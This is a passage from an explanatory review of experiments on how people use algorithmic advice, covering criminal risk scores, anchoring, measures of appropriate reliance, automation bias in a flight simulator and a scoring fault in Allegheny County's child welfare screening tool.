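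Some of these changes are hard to explain as responses to the score. In 303 cases, participants changed from "no" to "yes" and so matched the instrument, but in 47.5% of these the score was lower than the participant's own first estimate. For example, someone who had estimated 65% and answered "no" might have seen a score of 55% and then answered "yes". Perhaps 55% looked high on the screen, or perhaps the person reconsidered the case.

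### An experiment with yes/no advice

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, avoided part of this ambiguity by giving participants a yes/no prediction instead of a percentage. They used Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to recruit people in the United States whose profiles listed jury service. After attention checks, 103 people remained in the first study.

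All participants judged the same 50 defendants, drawn from the 1,000 Broward County cases in Dressel and Farid's experiment. For each defendant, they read a short description, predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw a computer program's prediction and were told that the program was right for 68% of defendants. After that, they could change both their prediction and their confidence. The program was a simple statistical model that the researchers had built from the Broward data. Participants received £2 regardless of their accuracy.

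Participants changed their prediction in 390 of the 5,150 pairs of answers (7.6%). They moved towards the program's prediction in 340 of these and away from it in 50. Agreement with the program rose from 71.7% to 77.3%.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants initially disagreed with the program in 1,458 cases and switched to its answer in 23% of them. In Fogliato and colleagues' two-step group, the figure was about 18%. The two experiments are closer than their agreement rates suggest, although Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants were much less likely to change to an answer that contradicted the program. They saw a plain "will" or "will not" rather than a percentage, which may have prevented some of these switches.

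The override rates from the three experiments rest on different criteria:

| Experiment | What counts as an override | Before seeing the score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, June 2018 | Any answer other than the score, rounded to the nearest 10% | Not measured | 59.2% |
| Fogliato and colleagues, two-step group | A "yes" when the score is 50% or less, or a "no" when it is above 50% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
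| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, first study | A yes/no answer that contradicts the program's | 28.3% | 22.7% |

In the last of these experiments, participants had kept their first answer in 1,118 of the 1,168 cases where their final answer contradicted the program. Overrides in two-step experiments usually happen this way, and seldom because someone first agreed with the program and then changed their mind.

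Participants' final answers differed from the program's most often on the harder cases, with difficulty measured by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues as how close a defendant's COMPAS score was to the middle of its scale. Participants never saw that score. Tan and colleagues found that people and instruments rely on the same few facts, which probably explains the pattern.

The researchers suspected that telling people the program was 68% accurate had made them take it less seriously. They kept the statement because the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires warnings about accuracy when judges in that state receive COMPAS scores. The suspicion is plausible, since *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that several experiments have found that people rely more on systems they have been told, or have seen, are more accurate.

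Participants whose first answer matched the program's were about one point more confident at the end than those whose first answer differed. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that agreement raises confidence and disagreement lowers it. Case difficulty may also explain the difference, because people agree with the program more often on easy cases, where they would have been more confident anyway.

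In a third study, paying participants to follow the program's advice made them more responsive to it, but paying them for correct predictions or for avoiding one particular kind of error did not. It seems that participants had noticed the program's prediction and could act on it, but did not see following it as the way to predict correctly.

### Do people resist high scores or low ones?

Fogliato and colleagues' participants were influenced more by the score when it was above their first estimate (average influence 0.45) than when it was below (0.33). The difference was larger for yes/no answers. When a participant and the instrument disagreed at first, the participant switched to match it 49.8% of the time if it predicted re-arrest, but only 14.8% of the time if it predicted no re-arrest.

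Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded the opposite from their experiment. They estimated that a participant had an 8.45% chance of switching to "no" when the program advised it, and a 5.7% chance of switching to "yes" when it advised that. They had expected this difference because criminal law presumes innocence.

Much of the contradiction disappears when we count only the cases in which the participant initially disagreed with the program. Those percentages also include the cases in which they already agreed, and participants agreed with its "yes" predictions far more often. They initially disagreed with a "no" from the program 1,149 times and with a "yes" only 309 times. After they saw the advice, these disagreements fell to 939 and 229, a drop of 18% for "no" predictions and 26% for "yes" predictions. As in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, a larger share of those who initially disagreed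 changed their answer when the program predicted a crime.

In most of the disagreements in both experiments, the person predicted a crime and the instrument did not, and people were less willing to move towards the instrument's estimate in these cases. This matters for a court that introduces an instrument in order to release more people.

### Different people use the score differently

An average influence of 0.37 could mean that everyone moves 37% of the way to the score, or that 37 people in 100 adopt the score and the other 63 ignore it. If judges behaved in the second way, a defendant's treatment would depend heavily on which judge he got.

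Fogliato and colleagues found that few people always adopted the score or always ignored it. Of the 271 participants in the two-step group, 17 matched the score every time, 19 never revised an estimate, and 29 always averaged their own estimate with the score. The other 206 followed no such fixed rule and might adopt the score for one defendant and disregard it for the next.

Green and Chen also asked participants to describe what they had done, and 156 did. Of these, 79 said they had started from the score, 58 said they had judged the case first, 10 (about 6%) said they had followed the score every time, and 9 (about 6%) said they had ignored it. One participant who always followed the score wrote, "It's probably smarter than I am," and one who ignored it felt "the percentages were too low". The last two proportions are similar to participants' behaviour in the later experiment, where 6%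 always followed the score and 7% never used it.

The question was optional, and 148 of the 304 people who saw scores gave no usable description of a strategy. But participants had some idea of how much the score had affected them. Those who reported more influence had generally moved their predictions closer to the score. This relationship was clear in Green and Chen's data and weaker in Fogliato and colleagues'.

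People who said they trusted the instrument moved further towards its score. In Fogliato and colleagues' two-step group, about 79% said they trusted it, and they moved an average of 42% of the way towards the score. The others moved an average of 25% of the way.

### Aversion or appreciation?

Psychologists disagree about whether people are generally too reluctant to use algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argued in 2015 that they are. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), they found that people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even when it outperforms humans. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from this finding. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines as following identical advice more when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

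The same person can show both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. Suppose a judge who thinks a defendant's risk is 60% hears an estimate of 35%. She moves to 52% if the estimate comes from a colleague and to 48% if it comes from an instrument. She has given the instrument more weight than the colleague, which is appreciation. But if the instrument is much more accurate than she is, she should have moved nearly all the way to 35%, so she has also given it too little weight, which is aversion. Experiments that compare an algorithm with another adviser can therefore find appreciation while those that compare it with the participant's own judgement find aversion, and both results can be right.

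Green and Chen point out that their figure of 0.61 is above 0.5, so their participants put more weight on the score than on their own judgement. Yet 0.61 was still too low for people who had almost no information that the instrument lacked. None of the risk experiments described so far included a human adviser who gave the same numbers, so they cannot show whether participants gave the score too little weight because it came from an algorithm. Yaniv's participants also gave too little weight to advice from other people.

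Self-confidence probably explains part of the shortfall. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes reliance as a balance between people's confidence in the system and their confidence in themselves. People who feel sure of their own skill may use an algorithm less even when it is reliable. This is consistent with people following an algorithm's advice more than a stranger's while still preferring their own opinion to both.

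The choice of comparison does not fully resolve the dispute, however. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite an experiment that compared advice labelled as human with advice labelled as statistical, much as Logg and colleagues did, and found that the statistical advice had a substantially smaller effect. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* concludes that attitudes depend on the context, which is true but too general for a court to know which result to expect.

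### Does seeing an algorithm err make people use it less?

The aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described begins when people see the algorithm make a mistake. Participants in Green and Chen's June 2018 experiment never found out whether a score was right, and Fogliato and colleagues stopped giving feedback before they showed the first score. Seeing the algorithm make mistakes therefore can't explain why influence stayed below 1 in those experiments.

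In their second study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether people follow a program less after seeing it make errors. They told participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. Some participants began with a run of cases in which the program was mostly wrong, and others with a run in which it was mostly right. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they followed the program, either in the first 20 cases or in the 30 that followed. Receiving feedback made no significant difference either.

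This is weaker evidence against algorithm aversion than it may seem. Each version of the study had only 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants had also read that the program was right only 68% of the time, so its mistakes may not have surprised them. And the feedback showed them their own mistakes as well as the program's, which could have reduced their confidence in both.

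Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also proposed a remedy in a follow-up paper, based on the finding in its title that people will use imperfect algorithms "if they can (even slightly) modify them". Participants in the risk experiments could already modify the score, as judges can, and most made some use of it. But this freedom also allows overrides, and Green and Chen cite the same paper as evidence that people often deviate from algorithmic forecasts incorrectly.

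### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have tested chatbots and workplace AI systems rather than single scores, and most do not concern risk. They are still relevant to questions the older disagreement left open, including whether people who like an algorithm's advice act on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) analysed 294 conversations in which people discussed a donation, 150 with a human adviser and 144 with a large language model. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did when money was at stake. A donation has no correct answer, so the participants had less reason to defer than someone predicting an arrest. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a stated preference for algorithms as a measure of their influence.

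Disagreement with the algorithm may also cause resistance in itself. In *Partner or Rival?*, Ansari and Ghasemaghaei (2026) ran an experiment with 432 employees in which AI recommendations conflicted with the employees' own judgement to varying degrees. More conflict caused more cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two incompatible views, which in turn increased aversion to the AI. Conflict caused more discomfort when the decision was critical and when employees saw the AI as a competitor. Bail and sentencing decisions are critical, so one might expect strong resistance there.

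The risk experiments provide no evidence that people ignore scores far from their own view. In the June 2018 experiment, the score's influence increased with its distance from the control group's average. In Fogliato and colleagues' two-step group, influence increased slightly with the gap between the score and the first estimate when the score was lower, but was unrelated to the gap when the score was higher. A large disagreement may persuade people that their first guess was wrong, even if it is unpleasant. The online participants also had little at stake, and a score that contradicted them didn't threaten their jobs.

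Research on advice in general still finds that people use too little of it. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) described a study in *Communications Psychology* in which people adapted to the advice they received but used it less than they could have. People may also have private knowledge, a difficulty that the online experiments mostly leave out. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* cites Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), who found that people with information of their own weigh AI advice naively. It also cites a more hopeful result from DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues (2025), in which warnings and endorsements helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases.

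Most of these experiments last less than an hour, and people may change as they get used to an algorithm. *The Confidence Equation*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies in which people rated companies' credit with help from an AI. Over three sessions, their first estimates became more like the AI's suggestions, and their overall accuracy improved. A two-step experiment's influence figure would leave out this learning, as probably happened in Green and Chen's Update condition.

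## Does seeing the score first anchor people's estimates?

Anchoring became a standard topic in psychology after 1974, when Tversky and Kahneman described a wheel-of-fortune experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. The wheel stopped at either 10 or 65. Each participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. According to Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. That 20-point gap is 36% of the 55-point gap between the two irrelevant numbers on the wheel.

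The usual explanation is that people first consider whether the anchor could be the answer and then adjust away from it, but stop too soon. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), who asked legal professionals to throw a pair of loaded dice before choosing a prison sentence for a shoplifter. Those who threw a high number chose eight months on average, compared with five months for those who threw a low number.

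### Anchoring or sensible updating?

Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a risk score contains information, so moving towards it doesn't prove bias. A judge is anchoring if she ends with an estimate closer to the score because she saw it earlier. The order shouldn't affect her final estimate. Suppose she starts from odds of 1 to 1 that a man will be arrested again. His file triples the odds to 3 to 1 (a 75% chance), and the score then divides them by three, back to 1 to 1 (50%). If she sees the score first, it cuts the odds to 1 to 3 (25%), and the file triples them back to 1 to 1. If the score uses some of the same facts as the file, whichever she sees second should change the odds less than it would alone, but the end point is still the same.

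Researchers can therefore test for anchoring by giving participants the same information in different orders, or by showing them a number they know to be worthless. The risk experiments used the first method, comparing simultaneous presentation with two-step presentation. Neither group sees the score before the case, which weakens the test. Participants with both on one screen can read the profile, form a view and only then look at the score, as some of Green and Chen's 2018 participants said they had done.

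The two-step presentation also adds a second possible anchor, the participant's own first answer. People who stick to that answer will stay further from the score. Either kind of anchoring would therefore leave final answers closer to the score in the simultaneous group than in the two-step group.

### Changing the number itself

Vaccaro (2019), in *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making*, kept the order fixed and altered the scores. All participants judged the same 40 defendants from Broward County, whose profiles came with a COMPAS score. One group saw the real score minus three points and the other saw it plus three, within a range of 0 to 10, so a defendant whose real score was 5 appeared as a 2 to some people and as an 8 to others. Participants then rated each defendant's risk themselves.

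The average rating was 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised scores. Vaccaro describes the lowered-score group's ratings as 42.3% lower, dividing the difference by the midpoint of the two averages. They were 35% lower than the raised-score group's average. Across the 40 defendants, the difference between the groups' ratings was on average 57% of the difference between the scores they saw, which is close to the influence of 0.61 that Green and Chen measured with unaltered scores.

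Vaccaro concluded that the scores acted as anchors. The experiment clearly shows that they influenced people's estimates, but it doesn't separate anchoring from sensible updating. Participants read that COMPAS was software for predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime, and they had no reason to suspect that anyone had changed the scores. Someone who trusts the software and has only a short profile to go on should rate a defendant's risk higher when the score is 8 than when it is 2. The people who watched the wheel of fortune had no such reason to change their estimates. A third group who knew that their scores were random would have shown how much of the 57% was anchoring.

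The result still matters for courts, whatever its cause. If an instrument's scores are three points too high, people who use it will carry much of that error into their own estimates, perhaps without realising it. Vaccaro found that participants could only sometimes tell when the score had influenced them.

Her other experiment used real scores, which didn't improve people's accuracy. A control group of 75 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether the same 40 defendants would commit another crime within two years and were right 54.2% of the time. Another 75 saw the COMPAS scores as well and were right 51.0% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). A third group of 75, who also read a warning about possible racial bias in the scores, were right 53.5% of the time. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time.

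Two differences help explain why scores moved people so much in one experiment and left their accuracy unchanged in the other. The first result is about ratings on a scale, while the second is about yes/no answers, which people seldom change. People in the first experiment also saw scores that were three points too high or three points too low, which left far more room for a difference between groups than showing one group the real score and the other no score.

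### Predicting first on bail and loans

In March 2019, Green and Chen tested the effect of order on both of their tasks. Update was the two-step condition, and RA Prediction was the simultaneous one. The table gives average Brier scores, where higher is better.

| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score at any time | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Two-step, first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Simultaneous | 0.774 | 0.802 |
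| Two-step, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The instrument alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants who predicted before seeing the score ended up more accurate, by 0.008 on bail (p = 0.041) and 0.011 on loans (p = 0.019). These differences are tiny compared with the variation between single predictions, at 0.03 and 0.05 of a standard deviation, but they are larger relative to the room for improvement. Green and Chen calculated that the two-step group closed 60% of the gap between unaided people and the instrument on bail and 82% on loans, compared with 46% and 68% for the simultaneous group. The p-values alone are not strong evidence, and neither would have met the 0.001 threshold that Fogliato and colleagues set for their own study, but the difference was in the same direction in both tasks.

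The two-step group's advantage is more consistent with people giving the score extra weight after making their own prediction than with anchoring harming the accuracy of people who saw the score at once. The instrument predicted better than the participants did, and Green and Chen found that accuracy was higher in the conditions where people matched the score more often. If seeing the score at once had pulled people harder towards it, they should have been more accurate. Later researchers still often mention this result in discussions of anchoring.

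Part of the gain probably came from what people learned from the scores on earlier cases, as Green and Chen suggest. On bail, the two-step group had a total advantage of 0.032 over the unaided group, and 0.022 of that was present before they saw the score for the case they were judging. On loans, 0.042 of the 0.056 advantage was present at that point. First answers improved over the 40 bail cases (p = 0.015), and on loans they improved sharply after the first case.

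The training seems to have been very effective. Participants still working from the profile alone did almost as well as those who could see the score (0.772 against 0.774 on bail, and 0.799 against 0.802 on loans).

But both groups saw 40 scores, so learning can fully explain why the two-step group beat the simultaneous group only if people learn more when they predict first. This is plausible, because someone who commits to 60% and then sees 35% finds out that she was 25 points higher than the instrument, whereas someone who sees the profile and the score together may never work out what she would have predicted. Green and Chen could have tested this by withholding the score from both groups for a few cases at the end and comparing their unaided predictions, but they didn't.

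### The reverse of anchoring

In a 2021 experiment that Fogliato and colleagues designed to detect anchoring, people who saw the score from the start gave final estimates further from it than people who made their own estimate first and then revised it. Anchoring would have produced the opposite result. Final estimates were on average 16.1 percentage points from the score in the first group and 13.3 in the second, whose initial estimates had been 18.8 points away. The median distances for final estimates were 11 and 8 points.

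The two-step group's first answers are a rough estimate of what the simultaneous group would have predicted without a score. On that assumption, people who saw the score alongside the profile closed only 14% of the distance to it (from 18.8 to 16.1), while people who saw it after giving a first answer closed 29% (from 18.8 to 13.3).

The order made no difference to the yes/no answers. Both groups contradicted the instrument in 34.6% of cases, and their accuracy was nearly the same, at 57.4% in the simultaneous group and 57.6% in the two-step group. A shift of two or three points in a probability will rarely change a yes to a no.

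Careless answers don't seem to have hidden an anchoring effect. Fogliato and colleagues still found none when they excluded predictions made in less than 3, 5 or 10 seconds. Their statistical tests treated all predictions as independent, although each participant made 25 of them with the score, so the difference between the groups is less certain than the tests imply. But each group had about 260 people or more, and anchoring predicts a difference between the groups, so even finding no difference would have counted against it.

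Fogliato and colleagues suggest that agency helps explain why people would move closer to a score after committing themselves to a different answer. Participants in the two-step group had already shown that they could do the task themselves, so they may have felt free to accept the score. Those in the simultaneous group may have felt they had to give a different answer to prove they weren't just copying. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

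Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that people who predicted first could see how similar the score was to their own estimate, and so came to trust the instrument more. Their own data don't fit this explanation well. About 79% of the two-step group said they trusted the instrument, compared with 77% of the simultaneous group, and the difference was not significant. In the fortieth case, everyone saw the profile and score together. If predicting first had built trust, the two-step group should have stayed closer to the score there too, but the researchers found no substantial difference. With only one answer per person, though, they could easily have missed a gap of a few points.

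A simpler possibility is that asking for a second estimate itself invites a revision. A participant who has just answered 60% sees the same profile again, now with a score and an empty answer box, and may reasonably infer that the researchers expect her to use the score. The score also gets her full attention because she has already read everything else on the screen. The simultaneous group had to take in the profile and the score at once, and many of them probably only glanced at the score. This would explain why the effect seems to have disappeared when the two-step procedure ended, but it is untested because no group answered twice without seeing a score.

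Participants' own accounts are consistent with either the agency explanation or the invitation-to-revise explanation. Those in the two-step group said they had revised 59% of their risk estimates because of the instrument, compared with 36% in the simultaneous group. But the question meant something different to the simultaneous group, who answered only once and had no earlier estimate to revise. Fogliato and colleagues think that writing down a first estimate may have made people more aware of the score's effect on them.

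### When the advice is wrong

Moving closer to the score was usually wise in these experiments, but order may matter in another way when the advice is clearly wrong.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this in two experiments about guilt rather than future crime. They had in mind RisCanvi, an instrument that officials in Catalonia use to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials see the system's assessment first, then validate or modify it without recording a judgement of their own. According to figures the paper cites, they disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. This low rate doesn't prove anchoring, because nobody knows how often the officials would have reached the same assessment without seeing RisCanvi's.

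In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants, accused of homicide, threats and trespassing. For each case they read a description and seven witness statements. The statements in a case all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two did so less clearly than the rest. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Seventy-six participants first confirmed or modified the AI's assessment, then gave their own judgement with the assessment no longer on the screen. The other 74 gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment and confirming or modifying it. The researchers preregistered the second experiment, which used five statements per case.

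Incorrect AI support made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they received it before judging. Anchoring theory predicts this result, which seems to contradict Fogliato and colleagues.

Differences between the designs could explain the disagreement. The people who judged first had not yet seen the AI's mistake in the third case. Comparing their first judgements with those of people who had seen the mistake shows that wrong advice influences people, much as comparing a group that sees a score with a group that doesn't would. A better test of whether order matters would compare the two groups' final answers, after both had seen all the information.

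The AI-first group also had to confirm or modify the assessment, and someone who has just confirmed a "high probability of guilt" may not want to contradict herself a moment later. Fogliato and colleagues' simultaneous group didn't have to do this. Finally, each participant in the first experiment encountered the AI's error only once, so the result depends on a single answer from each of 150 people.

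Agudo and colleagues describe a similar finding by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in a quite different task. Participants looked at a plate of food, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. When the AI was wrong, participants who answered before seeing its suggestion followed it less and performed better than those who saw it first, although they still followed some of its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues call the requirement to answer first a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think analytically before they can get a quick answer.

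These results are compatible with the risk experiments if predicting first gives people something to compare the advice with. Someone who has read seven statements suggesting innocence and answered "innocent" has good reason to keep that answer when the AI says the opposite, while someone who has guessed 60% from a short profile has much less reason to keep theirs. Predicting first could then increase the influence of good advice and reduce the influence of bad advice, but none of these experiments tested both effects in the same task.

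### What could an ideal user have achieved?

Fogliato and colleagues found that the two groups were about equally accurate and concluded that order made no difference to performance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) question this conclusion in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, because equal accuracy means equal success only if both groups had the same opportunity to do well. They propose a way to measure that opportunity.

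Their method compares real participants with an ideal user who knows her own prediction, the instrument's prediction and the facts of the case, and chooses whichever prediction would earn her more on average. Suppose a person and an instrument each answer yes or no about 100 defendants. They agree on 70 and are right about 48 of those. They disagree on the other 30. In 20 of these the defendant is young, and the instrument is right 16 times and the person 4 times. In the remaining 10 the defendant is older, and the instrument is right twice and the person 8 times.

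| How the user settles the 30 disagreements | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 60 |
| Always follows the instrument | 66 |
| Follows it for the young defendants only | 72 |
| Follows it 15 times, all for young defendants | 69 |
| Follows it 15 times, chosen at random | 63 |

Guo and colleagues call the result of the better of the two fixed policies the rational baseline, which here is 66 right answers. The rational benchmark is the ideal user's result, 72. The gap of 6 is the most that this person and this instrument can gain by working together, and real performance can be interpreted only relative to that gap.

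Suppose a real participant gets 63 right and follows the instrument in 15 of the 30 disagreements. She has lost 9 right answers compared with the ideal user, and the framework divides this loss into two parts. An ideal user would follow the instrument 20 times. Someone limited to 15 could still get 69 right by choosing the best 15 cases, so following it too seldom costs 3 right answers. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other 6 are discrimination loss, the cost of following the instrument in the wrong cases. They express both as fractions of the possible gain:

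reliance loss = (72 − 69) ÷ (72 − 66) = 0.5

discrimination loss = (69 − 63) ÷ (72 − 66) = 1

The total can exceed 1 because a participant can do worse than the baseline, as this one does. She would have done better by following the instrument every time.

The distinction is useful because the two losses have different remedies. A participant with a high reliance loss needs to know how accurate the instrument is overall, while one with a high discrimination loss needs help recognising the cases where it is likely to be wrong. The distinction also avoids a misleading feature of the usual definitions, which count following the instrument as over-reliance whenever the instrument turns out to be wrong. The ideal user in the example follows it for all 20 young defendants and is wrong about four. The usual definitions would count those four cases as over-reliance, even though no other policy would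 have served her better.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to Fogliato and colleagues' data and found that the baseline and the benchmark differed between the two groups, with a slightly higher baseline in the simultaneous group. The two-step group had therefore done better relative to what was possible, although the groups' raw performance was similar. It had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people closer to the right overall amount of reliance without helping them recognise when the instrument was likely to be wrong.

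This supports the two-step presentation but not the anchoring hypothesis. Anchoring would make the simultaneous group rely too much on the score, and there is no evidence of that in Fogliato and colleagues' data.

The reanalysis has weaknesses of its own. Calculating how often people follow an instrument that disagrees with them requires knowing what they would have predicted without it. The simultaneous group gave no unaided predictions, so their reliance loss depends on an assumption about what those predictions would have been. The framework also assumes that the ideal user chooses either her own prediction or the instrument's. This works for yes/no answers, but people who give probabilities usually settle somewhere in between, a limitation that Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

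Their main calculation also sets the benchmark higher than any real person could reach, because it treats the recorded cases as if they fully captured the relationship between facts and outcomes. Almost no two of the 3,521 offenders in the experiment had the same profile and predictions, so the ideal user in effect knows how each case turned out. Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation after grouping similar cases, which removes much of this hindsight, and report that their conclusions held. One sentence in the appendix on this check could mean that the simultaneous group had better reliance, which would contradict the main text, but it is probably a wording error.

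They also conclude that people are better at giving probabilities than at answering yes or no, but this result is largely due to how they graded the answers. They used the Brier score for both, on a scale where higher is better. A person who gets 58% of her yes/no answers right scores 0.58, while someone who knows nothing and answers 50% every time scores 0.75.

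## Do people notice when the score is wrong?

Most participants in these experiments would have done better to follow the score more closely, but a score can be wrong, and then the person using it may be the only safeguard. Automation bias can lead that person to make a commission error, which is following a wrong output, or an omission error, which is missing a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a worker on a child abuse hotline makes a commission error if a mistakenly high score leads her to send an investigator to a family when nothing in the call or the records suggests danger. She makes an omission error if a mistakenly low score leads her to close a case that the records show to be serious.

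### Missed warnings in a flight simulator

Much of the early research on these errors was about cockpits. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student flew eight short flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

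The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Everyone could see the same map and gauges, so having the aid must have made students less watchful. The aid also gave a wrong instruction six times, and students followed it 3.92 times on average (65%). Almost a quarter of them followed it all six times. Students without the aid had no instructions to follow, so the two groups can't be compared on this measure.

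The aid still improved performance overall: students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Average accuracy can therefore rise even while people miss problems they would have caught on their own.

On average, students guessed that 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain their errors. Both kinds of error were more common among students who said the aid had let them hand over responsibility for watching the map and gauges.

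Skitka and her co-authors tested some possible remedies in a follow-up with 144 students. Neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction reduced either kind of error. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because an instruction gives a trained person something to check, while nothing reminds them to look at the gauges when the aid has missed a problem.

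### What counts as a wrong score

Unlike the students, who could see the right answer on the gauges, a judge has no way to see a defendant's true risk. The outcome doesn't show whether a score was right, because a defendant whose risk really is low can still be arrested again. If an instrument correctly gives 100 defendants a 20% risk, about 20 of them will be arrested, and a researcher who judged scores by outcomes would count those 20 correct scores as errors. If missing records lead the instrument to give the same 20% score to another 100 defendants whose true risk is 60%, about 40 of them will not be arrested, and the researcher would count those 40 wrong scores as correct.

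A better test compares how people respond to scores that are wrong for a known reason, such as missing data, with how they respond to correct scores. If a judge overrides 40 of 100 faulty scores and 40 of 100 correct ones, she isn't telling them apart. If she overrides only 10 of the correct ones, she can tell the difference at least some of the time. Vaccaro's experiment with altered COMPAS scores did not allow this comparison, because both of its groups saw altered scores.

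### A fault in a child welfare tool

The closest thing to this test in a real agency resulted from a technical fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk assessment tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, for its child welfare hotline. The fault then caused it to display wrong scores for some calls. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether call workers followed wrong scores as readily as correct ones.

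When someone reports a concern about a child, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, or send it for investigation. For each child, the instrument estimates the risk that the agency will place the child outside the home and the risk that someone will call about the child again. It converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the call. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the worker also sees the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still close the case without an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

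The fault affected the score's inputs. When the tool looked up a family's records during a call, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores, so they could compare the score each worker saw with the one she should have seen. The two were usually the same or close, but some pairs differed by many points.

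The researchers used data from January 2015 to December 2017. They excluded calls without a score. They also excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because workers had no decision to make on those. This left 11,802 calls.

Workers clearly used the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after the county introduced it, probably because the county could investigate only so many, but they chose different calls. Among calls whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

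They also treated wrong scores differently from correct ones:

- **Wrongly labelled calls.** Workers screened in 66% of all the calls that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. The 66% includes the wrongly labelled calls, so the figure for correctly labelled calls must have been higher still.
- **Scores that were too low.** Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest.
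- **High-risk calls without the label.** Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw. This held even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The outcomes of investigations suggest that the workers were right about the scores that were too low. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family needs services. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers decided that the family needed services in more than half of those that should have had a higher score, compared with 15% of the others.

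Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They screened in fewer of these calls only when the displayed score was in the highest range. Even there, they screened in 57% of the wrongly labelled calls, about the same as the 58% of truly high-risk calls they had screened in before they had the instrument. So workers seem to have avoided omission errors better than commission errors, perhaps because missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Maryland study that found the opposite pattern among judges. When people had miscalculated sentencing recommendations, judges discounted those that were too high but, for violent offences, tended to accept those that were too low.

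### What the call workers knew, and what the fault can't show

The call workers had information that the fault did not affect. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family in the county's data system, which still contained the correct records. They had also learned to judge calls before the instrument existed. The instrument showed them a score but not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of those facts might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers they didn't need to check the records themselves.

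None of this proves that workers noticed any errors. Someone who decides mainly from the call and the records will agree with the correct score more often than the faulty one, because the correct score is based on the same records. She can do this without suspecting that the displayed score is wrong. The child is just as safe whether or not she notices, but an agency that wants staff to report faults needs them to notice. In this case the fault continued to affect scores for some time.

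The rise in the rate of screening in high-risk calls, from 58% to 71%, is also hard to explain. If workers screened in these calls equally often whatever score they saw, then seeing a high score can't have caused the increase. The new instrument may have led workers to read the records more carefully in general, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal an effect.

The fault did not affect scores at random, either. A query that wrongly returns zero changes the score only if the correct result was not zero, so families whose scores were too low probably had longer histories than other families with the same displayed score. Workers may have learned about those histories from the caller. Some mismatches arose instead because the county's information about a family changed after the call. If a worker screened in a call and the investigation added facts that raised the recalculated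 score, the original score would look too low because of the worker's decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have affected the scores less than the fault did.

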